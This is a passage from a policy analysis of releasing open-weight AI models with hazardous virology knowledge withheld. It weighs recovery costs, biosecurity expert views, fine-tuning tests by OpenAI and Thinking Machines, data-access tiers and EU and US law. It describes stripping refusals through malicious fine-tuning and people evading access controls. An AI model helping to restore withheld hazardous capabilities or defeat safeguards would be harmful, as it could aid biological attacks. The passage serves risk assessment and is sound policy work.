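Vaccine researchers and other biologists would lose a useful tool, though some could retrain the model themselves. AI researchers are concerned about access to the models they study. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how superficial refusals are only because they could examine open weights. If a developer released a model without its hazardous module, researchers could examine the rest and check whether it still contains hazardous knowledge, which they can't do with a closed model. They couldn't examine the missing module, although outsiders have good reason to want it tested. Thinking Machines would let vetted safety researchers examine the weights before an open release, and a developer could do the same for a module it never intends to publish.

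Another objection is that removing dangerous material from a model's training data may make it worse at recognising misuse. Ethayarajh, a researcher, told the Financial Times that this could leave models "naive" about malicious purposes (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026). He added that omitting harmful data doesn't clearly turn a model into "a goody two-shoes".

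This matters little when a malicious person controls the model, because they can remove its refusals anyway, but it matters more to a business that offers an open-weight model to the public and wants to catch misuse. Such a business can add a separate classifier, and a filtered model may be good enough to build one from. OpenAI made its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers by fine-tuning gpt-oss, whose training data it had filtered. Tests would be needed to show whether such a classifier recognises hazardous biology as well as one built from an unfiltered model.

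### Who decides what counts as hazardous

Many people support open weights because they don't want a few companies to control AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers this the clearest argument for open models, *Media Monitor* reports. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, writes that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open, because otherwise a company lets them use it temporarily, under rules the company sets.

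Their principle leads to an objection to stripped releases, though neither of them was discussing those. A developer who removes virology from the public model and offers it to approved customers still decides who may use that knowledge, and also where virology ends and ordinary biology begins.

Modular training could make this worse, because it works on any subject a developer can label. One of GRAM's modules held Lisp, a programming language. AE Studio's newsletter quotes *Fortune* as saying that companies could one day "sell one model with different capability tiers unlocked for different customers". A company could publish a core that is bad at accounting, sell the accounting module and call this a safety measure. Many people in the industry already suspect such motives. Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter led David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, and others to accuse it of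 using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

One reply is that developers already choose what every model learns when they select its training data, usually without telling anyone. If they published a list of withheld subjects with a reason for each, users would know more than they do now, and outsiders could object if the list included a harmless subject such as accounting.

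Competition also offers some protection, because users can leave a developer who withholds too much if another developer publishes a comparable model with the missing parts included. That would be a good outcome if the missing part were accounting knowledge, but if it were virology, attackers could get the complete model too, and the first developer would have achieved little by withholding it.

Governments could set the categories instead, perhaps as part of the testing that Amodei wants. This would stop companies from choosing for commercial reasons, but people who distrust companies often distrust governments too. Krikorian complained that no rules describe how a government may have a model switched off. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if a risk is unacceptable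 and less burdensome measures can't reduce it. By that standard, removing one narrow subject could be preferable to banning the whole model, since it is a less burdensome way to reduce the risk. A rule that made every developer remove all of biology would be much harder to justify.

### Whether an incomplete model is open

The core of a modular model meets the July letter's definition of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer has kept a module.

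"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights". The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also publish the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models already fall short of this definition because their developers reveal too little about the data.

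As written, the definition applies to the system a developer publishes and doesn't require the developer to publish everything else it has. Software companies have long relied on this. GitLab, which signed the July letter, publishes one edition of its programming platform as open source and charges for a fuller one. Keeping the complete model secret therefore doesn't by itself prevent the core from being open source.

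The requirement to describe the training data is a bigger problem. The core of a GRAM model comes from a training run that included the hazardous documents, so a full account would have to describe them and explain how the developer trained the module. That would help anyone who wanted to rebuild the module. A developer may have to choose between meeting the definition and keeping the hazardous capability hard to recover. Filtering causes a milder conflict, because the developer has to explain what the filter removed but not how to train a model on it.

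*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes a law that would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. The law would exempt internal and research models. Under it, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on the day it released the model.

Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, wrote about closed models, but the law would also affect modular ones. A company couldn't sell the complete model to everyone and publish only the core. A virology service for a few vetted laboratories is harder to classify, since its users are customers but the public can't sign up. A developer who had filtered the training data and kept no other version could easily comply, because the public would get the same model as everyone else.

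## What do biosecurity experts say?

Biosecurity experts judge an open release with the hazardous parts withheld mainly by how much it would hinder someone who wanted to start an epidemic. Their estimates differ because they disagree about what stops such people now. Removing hazardous knowledge from open models could prevent an attack if would-be attackers lack that knowledge, but it would achieve much less if they lack laboratory skill or materials.

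### Why a partial barrier may be worth having

The case for withholding starts with how fast a disease can spread. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, and vaccines take much longer. Scientists shared the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020 and companies began designing vaccines within weeks, but mass vaccination in Europe and the United States didn't begin until December. A software company, by comparison, can send a fix to millions of computers within days. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls biological vulnerabilities "drastically harder to patch" than flaws in software.

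An attacker needs only one dangerous pathogen to get through, so defenders have to stop them all. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a team at RAND concluded that biology currently favours attackers. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and no need to hide, but that advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) expect AI to worsen the imbalance, because models can improve faster than anyone can build physical defences.

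A barrier that stops only some attackers is still valuable if a single successful attack could kill millions of people. Amodei singled out biology in his July statement for much the same reason. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, would remove more than advanced virology. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of language models' training data. He accepts that this would make the models less useful for some research, but thinks it would make them "very hard to misuse". His view is too optimistic for open-weight models, because people can retrain them.

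### One layer among several

Most experts who favour removing knowledge don't expect it to be enough. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, wants many imperfect defences layered like slices of Swiss cheese, so that each covers holes in the others. A RAND report of August 2026 takes the same approach. Its nine measures include controlling access to dangerous information, making materials harder to obtain and detecting misuse early, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, and argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) for building these defences before it does.

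SecureBio has given AI developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out of their training data, according to its *2025 in Review*. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions, while the most cautious closed model refused nearly all of them. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in ability. It concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can download a capable, permissive model for free.

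Of the test's 542 questions, 249 cover information that a model should refuse to give anyone, and 144 are harmless. The other 149 concern dual-use research, which SecureBio thinks a model should discuss with verified researchers but not with the general public. A developer who publishes the weights can't check who is asking, so they have to either remove the dual-use material or leave it in for everyone.

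Other experts have concentrated on checks before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found only one whose developer had met the testing standards it proposes, while most had met none of them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for national security risks.

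### Controlling the data as well as the model

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins argues in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that leaving viral data out of a model's training achieves little if anyone can download that data and train the model on it. Maiwald and colleagues showed that such training is cheap for protein models. Pannu thinks legitimate researchers should have the data, but nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

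*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it. Its authors include everyone who worked on Black and colleagues' study of Evo 2, among them Pannu and Maiwald.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Unrestricted |
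| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with download logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited users only, with hardware keys |
| 3 | Data on how transmissible, harmful or resistant to immunity and treatment human viruses are | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
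| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment with further checks |

At the upper levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computer system, run it there and take away only results that had passed a check, instead of receiving a copy of the data. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers analyse health records this way. Anyone who trained a model on high-hazard data inside such a system could not take the raw weights out, so the model could never be released with open weights.

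Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, which scientists could then appeal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Other countries would have to adopt similar rules because data crosses borders easily.

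The value of withholding hazardous data from an open model depends heavily on whether access to that data is controlled. If the data is public, training the model on it costs little more than the computing. If only approved researchers can get the data, an outsider has to steal it or repeat the experiments, which takes money and laboratory expertise. Bloomfield and colleagues say that good data controls would reduce concern about releasing models openly, so developers of open-weight models might benefit from restrictions on data.

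However, the proposal covers only data that scientists have yet to create. The virus sequences that the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out are already in public databases and would stay there, so the controls would not make those models harder to retrain. The controls would mostly apply to data from future experiments that link changes in a virus to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such experiments matter most, because it is hard to predict from a sequence alone how a virus will behave in a living host. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models get good at this, the levels will need revision.

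Stripped language models would benefit less, because the levels classify datasets and would not restrict the ordinary journal articles that describe practical virology.

### Objections from scientists who need open data

The most specific objection concerns emergencies. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia that praises the proposal, considers how it would have worked in early 2020. Much of the first research on how the virus entered human cells and evaded antibodies might have fallen under level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how serious this one would be. An expert panel would have had to decide without knowing, and even a short delay could have held up vaccines and tests.

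Even an exception fast enough to avoid this problem would permanently release some of the data that the system exists to protect, because data published during an outbreak can't be recalled afterward.

Scientists also have reason to expect slow decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues write that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that their decisions are hard to appeal. They propose fixed deadlines and independent appeals to avoid these problems. The secure computer systems would be expensive, especially for training large models, and small laboratories would need public money to use them.

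Controls on data access need not always reduce sharing. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data is already scattered across incompatible collections, which harms both science and security, and proposes managed access as part of the remedy. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) finds that data can meet the usual standards for good sharing even when its owners restrict who may use it. A common system could make some data easier to find and combine, which would help scientists who can't get the data now more than those who already download it freely.

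### Skill, materials and motive

Some experts doubt that a lack of knowledge is what prevents biological attacks. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that people with the skills to carry out an attack don't necessarily want to. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether attackers lacked knowledge or something else.

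Most groups that have sought biological weapons have failed, which CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, attributes to how complex the weapons are to build and use. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and determination when it tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993, but it failed because it lacked expertise. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy framework for open-weight models, cites this case as evidence that AI could supply such groups with the missing expertise.

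If skill and materials are the main obstacles, governments could do more by keeping those obstacles in place. Manheim wants to filter training data but says most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. One example is checking orders for synthetic DNA, which American law did not require when two senators introduced a bill on it in February 2026. Harvard's Belfer Center also recommends federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. These measures would work against an attacker using any model, including a stripped one that someone had retrained.

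### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of the sceptics' view, a trial held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, each person worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

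Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. People with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though that difference fell just short of significance. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

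Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who have never handled cells may learn more from watching someone do it than from reading instructions. The models also often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for the task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, and a novice could not easily spot the mistakes.

The trial doesn't show that the models made no difference, because so few people finished that the comparison had little statistical power. The researchers had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it to finish. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. When the researchers later combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times.

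The trial also can't show what later models do. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored above every human expert on SecureBio's written tests of biological knowledge. But a high score doesn't guarantee practical help. One of the models in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had beaten 94% of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, but novices with access to it did no better at the core tasks. Only another laboratory trial could show whether newer models help novices with those tasks. Novices may also have become better at using AI since 2025.

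The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial couldn't measure whether AI helps people obtain them. It also tested people with almost no experience, who may benefit least from AI because they can't judge its answers.

The result on growing cells may matter most when the hazardous parts of a model are withheld. AI seemed to help most with that task, and growing cells is a routine skill in many fields of biology, so a model without virology knowledge could probably still teach it.

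### Disagreement over how much AI adds

Experts who think AI adds considerable risk tend to rely on different evidence. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* reports that in Anthropic's own trial, people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it at writing plans for obtaining a biological weapon, a task that involves no hands-on work. Hong and colleagues' participants could use models from the same series, and a 2.53-fold effect would be close to the top of that study's plausible range. AI may help more with planning than with laboratory work.

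An early RAND study found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. A later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), concluded that newer models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also states that language models now give meaningful technical guidance. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because the experts considered different models.

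In a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 70% of more than 100 national security experts said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey combined these two answers, so it doesn't show how many experts think AI already increases the risk. The respondents worried most that AI would help less-skilled people and states. But most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virologist.

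### Chatbots and design tools

Whether novices or specialists gain more depends partly on the kind of AI. Someone with little training can ask a chatbot to explain a procedure or suggest why an experiment failed. A biological design tool, such as ESM3, may help create something that doesn't exist in nature, but users need to know what to put in and how to interpret the output.

Developers therefore remove virology from chatbots, which mainly affects people who would otherwise need a teacher. They filter viral data out of design tools, which mainly affects specialists, who are also the people most able to put the data back. Most design tools are open, and Transformer reports that a study by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, found that the more easily misused ones are no less likely to be open than the harmless ones. NTI recommends that developers give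 only verified users access to the riskier tools.

AI agents are making the distinction less clear. Richard Moulange of CLTR expects that within a few years people will ask an agent a question in plain language, and the agent will choose and run the specialist tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that they could already take the first steps in using such tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. The study did not establish how well the agents could design anything. GovAI points out that agents could also help experts test far more designs than before.

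Skilled users already seek this kind of help. Bettelheim and Owens report that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, people sought help making dangerous viruses more dangerous in the laboratory. Anthropic did not regard the cases as a sign of imminent attack, but said that researchers associated with "state actors of concern" routinely got around its access controls.

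Teran expects hands-on skill to become less of an obstacle too. Laboratory robots can't yet do everything a scientist does, but within two to five years automated systems may design molecules, test them and learn from the results in a continuous cycle. That would weaken the sceptics' main argument and make it more important to know what a language model stripped of hazardous knowledge can do with other software. Operating a design tool takes programming and general biology, which the developer would leave in the model, and the tool might supply some of the missing knowledge of viruses. Lee and colleagues tested complete models, so it is still unknown how much an agent without virology knowledge could achieve.

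## When would a stripped release add no danger, and how can that be tested?

Biosecurity experts disagree about how much AI adds to the danger of an attack. A developer deciding whether to publish a particular model has a narrower question, which is whether the release would make an attack any easier than it already is. The danger that a release adds beyond what people can already get by other routes is its marginal risk. A stripped release would add no danger if all five of these claims were true:

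1. The danger comes from a capability that the developer can identify.
2. The developer can remove that capability from the published weights.
3. Restoring it would cost a misuser at least as much as the cheapest existing way to get the same help.
4. The full version, if one exists, stays secure.
5. Nothing else in the model is too dangerous to publish.

If a freely available model already gives the same help with viruses, publishing another one makes an attack no easier, even if the developer removes nothing. If no such model exists, removing the hazardous parts protects people only while those parts are hard to restore.

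### Identifying, removing and guarding the capability

A developer can plausibly identify and remove practical virology. This is doubtful for hacking, because a model can learn much of it from ordinary code, and for deception, because it has no distinctive vocabulary.

If the developer filtered the training data and kept no complete version, the claim that the full version stays secure is true from the start, because there is nothing to leak. If the developer kept a removable module, the claim is a prediction. A leak of that module would let people restore the withheld capability with almost no effort, however difficult the developer found recovery to be before release.

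For the strongest models, the hardest claim to defend may be that nothing left in them is too dangerous to release. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview would still be good at hacking after its developer removed its knowledge of biological viruses. The developer would also have to show that the release adds no danger in cybersecurity, where hazardous capabilities are harder to remove.

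Tests also cover only the dangers developers have thought of, and may not cover all of those. OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biology, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Its study of gpt-oss left out self-improvement because the model was not close to the company's threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that. This was reasonable for gpt-oss, but the developer of a much stronger model couldn't assume the same.

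### Comparing the cost of recovery with the cost of other routes

Let A be the cost of the cheapest route to the dangerous help before the release, and let R be the recovery cost of the released model. After the release, a misuser can choose whichever route is cheaper:

cost after release = the smaller of A and R

The release therefore saves the misuser A − R if R is below A, and saves nothing otherwise. The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

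| A, cheapest existing route | R, recovery cost | Cost after release | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50,000 | $100 | None |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| $1 million | $3 million | $1 million | None |

In the second row, the release makes the help affordable to people who can spend $50,000 but not $1 million. People with less money still can't afford it. People with more could already have bought the help, but now save $950,000 that they can spend on a laboratory.

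R and A both include skill, time and the risk of getting caught, as well as money. For example, someone who tries to trick a hosted model into helping pays little for the account but may attract the company's attention. R and A also vary from person to person. Unlike a beginner, a virologist can judge a retrained model's answers, so R is lower for the virologist. But A is lower too, because a virologist can do more of the work without a model. A developer would have to compare R and A for each kind of misuser it worries about.

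The comparison also has to be between help of equal quality. Suppose a free model can answer simple questions about viruses, and the new release could solve difficult laboratory problems once someone restored its virology knowledge. The free model doesn't make A zero, because it can't give the better help.

Someone with a good set of virology papers could also use it to retrain the best open-weight model already available. They would have little reason to use the new release instead if its general ability is no better, especially if the older model already knows some virology. R therefore matters mainly when the published core is better than any model already public.

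### If an equally strong unfiltered model is already public

In this case A is close to zero. The download is free, and volunteers have often removed the refusals already. Running a very large model is cheap. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says that eight Nvidia H200 chips can run a compressed version of the company's 975-billion-parameter model. Eight would cost about $32 an hour at the hourly price of $4 per chip that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for their protein models.

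If a model with virology knowledge is already openly available, withholding virology from a new model of the same strength protects very little, because a misuser can use the existing one. The new release passes the marginal-risk test, but it would also have passed with the virology left in. Leaving it out deprives vaccine researchers of a useful tool.

Much of the market is already in this position, since the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Beam far outscore human experts on a virology test. Some other models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request from US government testers for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

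A developer's caution can therefore achieve little if its competitors don't share it. For example, in 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with biological and similar weapons, while DeepSeek published an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

But if every developer reasons that the knowledge is already public, none will withhold it, and each new generation of open models will be better at virology than the last. A developer might therefore reasonably withhold virology knowledge even when doing so achieves little now, in the hope of setting a norm that others will follow before models become much more dangerous. This argument depends on whether competitors would follow.

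### If the release is the strongest model available

Here a misuser has no equally good free alternative. They would have to get past a closed model's safeguards, hire an expert or use a weaker model, so A could be high. Whether the release makes an attack easier then depends on R.

The computing part of R seems low. It was less than $100 in the experiments so far, and would be about $7,000 for a model with a trillion parameters if the cost rose in proportion to size. The data and skill could cost far more, but nobody has measured either properly.

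Nobody has measured A in comparable terms either. So nobody has shown that, for the strongest open release, recovery is at least as hard as other routes, and this would be false if computing power were the only obstacle. A developer who wants to rely on the claim needs evidence that the necessary data or skill is hard to get. Unpublished laboratory know-how is more likely to be hard to get than virus sequences in public databases.

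### Why both costs can fall after a release

A falls as other developers publish better models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. SecureBio estimated a gap of about four months in biology. A stripped release as strong as the best closed models might therefore remain the strongest open model for less than a year.

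R can also fall, and more suddenly. Computing gets cheaper, training methods improve, AI agents make fine-tuning easier for beginners, and someone may publish a good collection of training text. Once one person uploads a restored copy, R is close to zero for everyone else.

The order in which the two costs fall matters. Suppose A is $1 million and R is $3 million on release day, as in the last row of the table. If another developer publishes an equally strong unfiltered model six months later, A falls to almost nothing and R no longer matters. But if someone uploads a restored copy after one month, the cost of getting the help falls from $1 million to almost nothing because of the stripped release, which the developer can't withdraw. For the release to add no danger, R has to stay above A until A has fallen for other reasons. A test on release day can't establish that it will, though a large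 gap between the two costs would make that more likely.

A fall in A also makes the next release look better without making anyone safer. Suppose each of ten releases scores two points higher on a virology test than the best model before it. Every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but the tenth model scores 20 points higher than the best model before the series began. OpenAI warns of this problem and advises developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A developer could do so by setting a level of ability above which it won't publish a model, whatever its competitors have done.

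### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

For its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. The company took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods. It first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. It then trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity.

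In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than the closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. In separate tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1, even when R1 could search the web. The retrained model was well below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models.

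Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from web browsing, and less from new knowledge in the weights. Testing a stripped model without web access could therefore make it look safer than it is.

The training made little difference in cybersecurity. Every version of the model, as well as o3, failed all the exercises on simulated networks unless the testers gave hints. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Better general-purpose agents might avoid these failures without knowing more about hacking, so a developer can't assume that a later model will be as harmless.

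OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To measure the effect of the halving, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. After removing refusals from both models, OpenAI found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability.

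OpenAI tentatively concludes from this that the reduction achieved little, but also that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. The evidence for both conclusions is weak because the two models may have differed in many other ways. The comparison also tested the effect of halving ordinary biology data, so it doesn't show how well the filters for hazardous documents worked.

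The study didn't test what would happen if an attacker trained gpt-oss on the documents the filters had removed. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations and says such training could improve the model further. The study was generally careful despite this gap, but this would be the most important test for a stripped release.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling in July 2026. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge, the ability to act on that knowledge, and harmful requests in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users.

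Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these versions were still comparable to existing open-weight models in the dangerous fields. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", because a model can also add danger by making an existing ability easier to use. It therefore considered whether Inkling's ability to process images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might help someone misuse the model.

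The model card supports the claim that Inkling was not the strongest open model. On one difficult academic exam, Inkling scored 29.7%, while the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 40.1%. But neither the card nor the company's blog post gives scores for the tests of dangerous biological or hacking ability, so readers have to take the conclusions about those abilities on trust.

Both companies relied on A being low, arguing that their models added little because similar open-weight models already existed. They could have made the same argument without removing anything. A developer couldn't use it if its stripped release was the best open model in the world.

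Thinking Machines' fine-tuning test would also be too easy for a stripped release to pass. If a model never learned virology, removing its refusals would reveal no knowledge of it, so the model would pass even if a few dollars' worth of recovery training could teach it the subject.

### What a test of a stripped model should add

The developer should state a recovery budget, meaning how much computing, text, time and expertise the testers had. Ideally, it would test several budgets, such as $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and report how much of the capability the testers recovered at each. Others could then compare these results with A again when A has changed.

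Testers should also try recovery training separately on the developer's withheld documents, which are probably the best material an attacker could hope for, and on whatever a separate team can find in public sources within a fixed time. If the public collection worked almost as well, the developer couldn't count on the data being hard to find. This would measure how hard it is to gather suitable data, which is the least understood part of the effort needed for recovery.

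Testers also need a matching model trained on the unfiltered data. Without one, they can't tell what share of the lost ability was restored by recovery training, which was the problem with Evo 2.

The developer of a modular model can get a nearly identical model with the dangerous capability by switching the module on. A developer who filters the training data has to train a second model on the unfiltered data, which would roughly double the cost of pretraining. Training pairs of smaller models and extrapolating would be cheaper, but existing studies have conflicting results on how recovery changes with model size. The developer would also have to guard or delete the model that has the dangerous capability.

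To estimate A, testers should give the best existing open-weight models the same training. OpenAI compared its retrained gpt-oss with competing models that it had not retrained, and acknowledged that this underestimated what those models could do. The comparison at least erred on the side of caution, because it made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous.

The tests should use practical problems as well as factual questions, and the model should have the tools a misuser would have. Testers should also fine-tune the model on harmless text to check whether the capability comes back, which would suggest that the developer had only suppressed it. If the developer keeps a module, testers should check how well it works with the published core, because that determines how much damage leaking it would do.

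The developer should set the pass mark before seeing the results and leave a wide margin for later falls in R. Outside testers should run at least some of the tests, and repeat them after release as methods improve. The developer can't undo a release, but can use the later results to decide whether the next one should go ahead. The developer should publish the budget and the results but not the method. OpenAI did something similar when it described its training only in general terms and kept the retrained weights private.

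### Releasing a model in tiers

Some researchers want developers to give wider access only as the evidence of safety improves. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers keep most models openly available but restrict those above a set danger threshold. Credentialed researchers could download a restricted model after an identity check, as they do with some medical data. Others could run experiments on it in a "sandbox" without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

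A stripped release would apply the same idea to parts of a model. Everyone could have the general-purpose core, while approved researchers used the virology module in a sandbox. The public would get more this way than if the whole model were restricted. Letting researchers download the module would be riskier, since a leaked copy would work with the public core.

Thinking Machines proposes a staged approach that lets users fine-tune a model on the company's servers before it publishes the weights. This stage could be especially useful for a stripped release, because vetted outsiders could try to restore the missing capability while the developer monitors them and can still cancel the release. The company hasn't yet said what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next.

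### Whether the law counts a removed capability

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, even if the model is released openly.

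According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong there by presenting evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, including information about how the developer selected the training data. But the Commission won't exempt a model because of measures that reduce its risks.

Removing virology from a model might count as either a lack of capability or a measure that reduces risk. It probably wouldn't exempt a very strong model, because a model that lacks only virology could still match the most advanced models in most other ways. The developer would still have all its duties, but could use the removal to help meet the duty to reduce risks.

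Under the guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run starts also counts as work on the same model. A public core and a private full version might therefore count as one model, and the developer would then have to assess their risks together.

American law is less settled. The federal government has a voluntary review of advanced models, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models made by American companies are exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the review's rules. Under such an exemption, the government neither credits a developer for removing a capability nor checks that the removal worked.

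MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, rejects the argument that open models should be exempt because users can remove their safeguards, making testing pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. Stripped releases are another reason to review open models, because reviewers can estimate how hard the withheld parts would be to recover before anyone downloads the weights.

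Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a system like this, how the regulator treated a stripped release would depend heavily on whether it tested the model as published or after recovery training.

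A separate federal draft would require large developers to publish a safety framework, much as recent state laws do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the framework would have to cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, measures to reduce that risk, and the security of model weights. A developer could list removing virology from the model as one of those measures, and describe how it protects a withheld module under security. Describing the removal this way wouldn't by itself reduce the developer's duties.

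The law could also reward removal directly. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, meaning protection from legal liability for companies that meet certain conditions. Lawmakers could make passing a recovery test one of those conditions.

### Whether someone who restores a capability takes on duties

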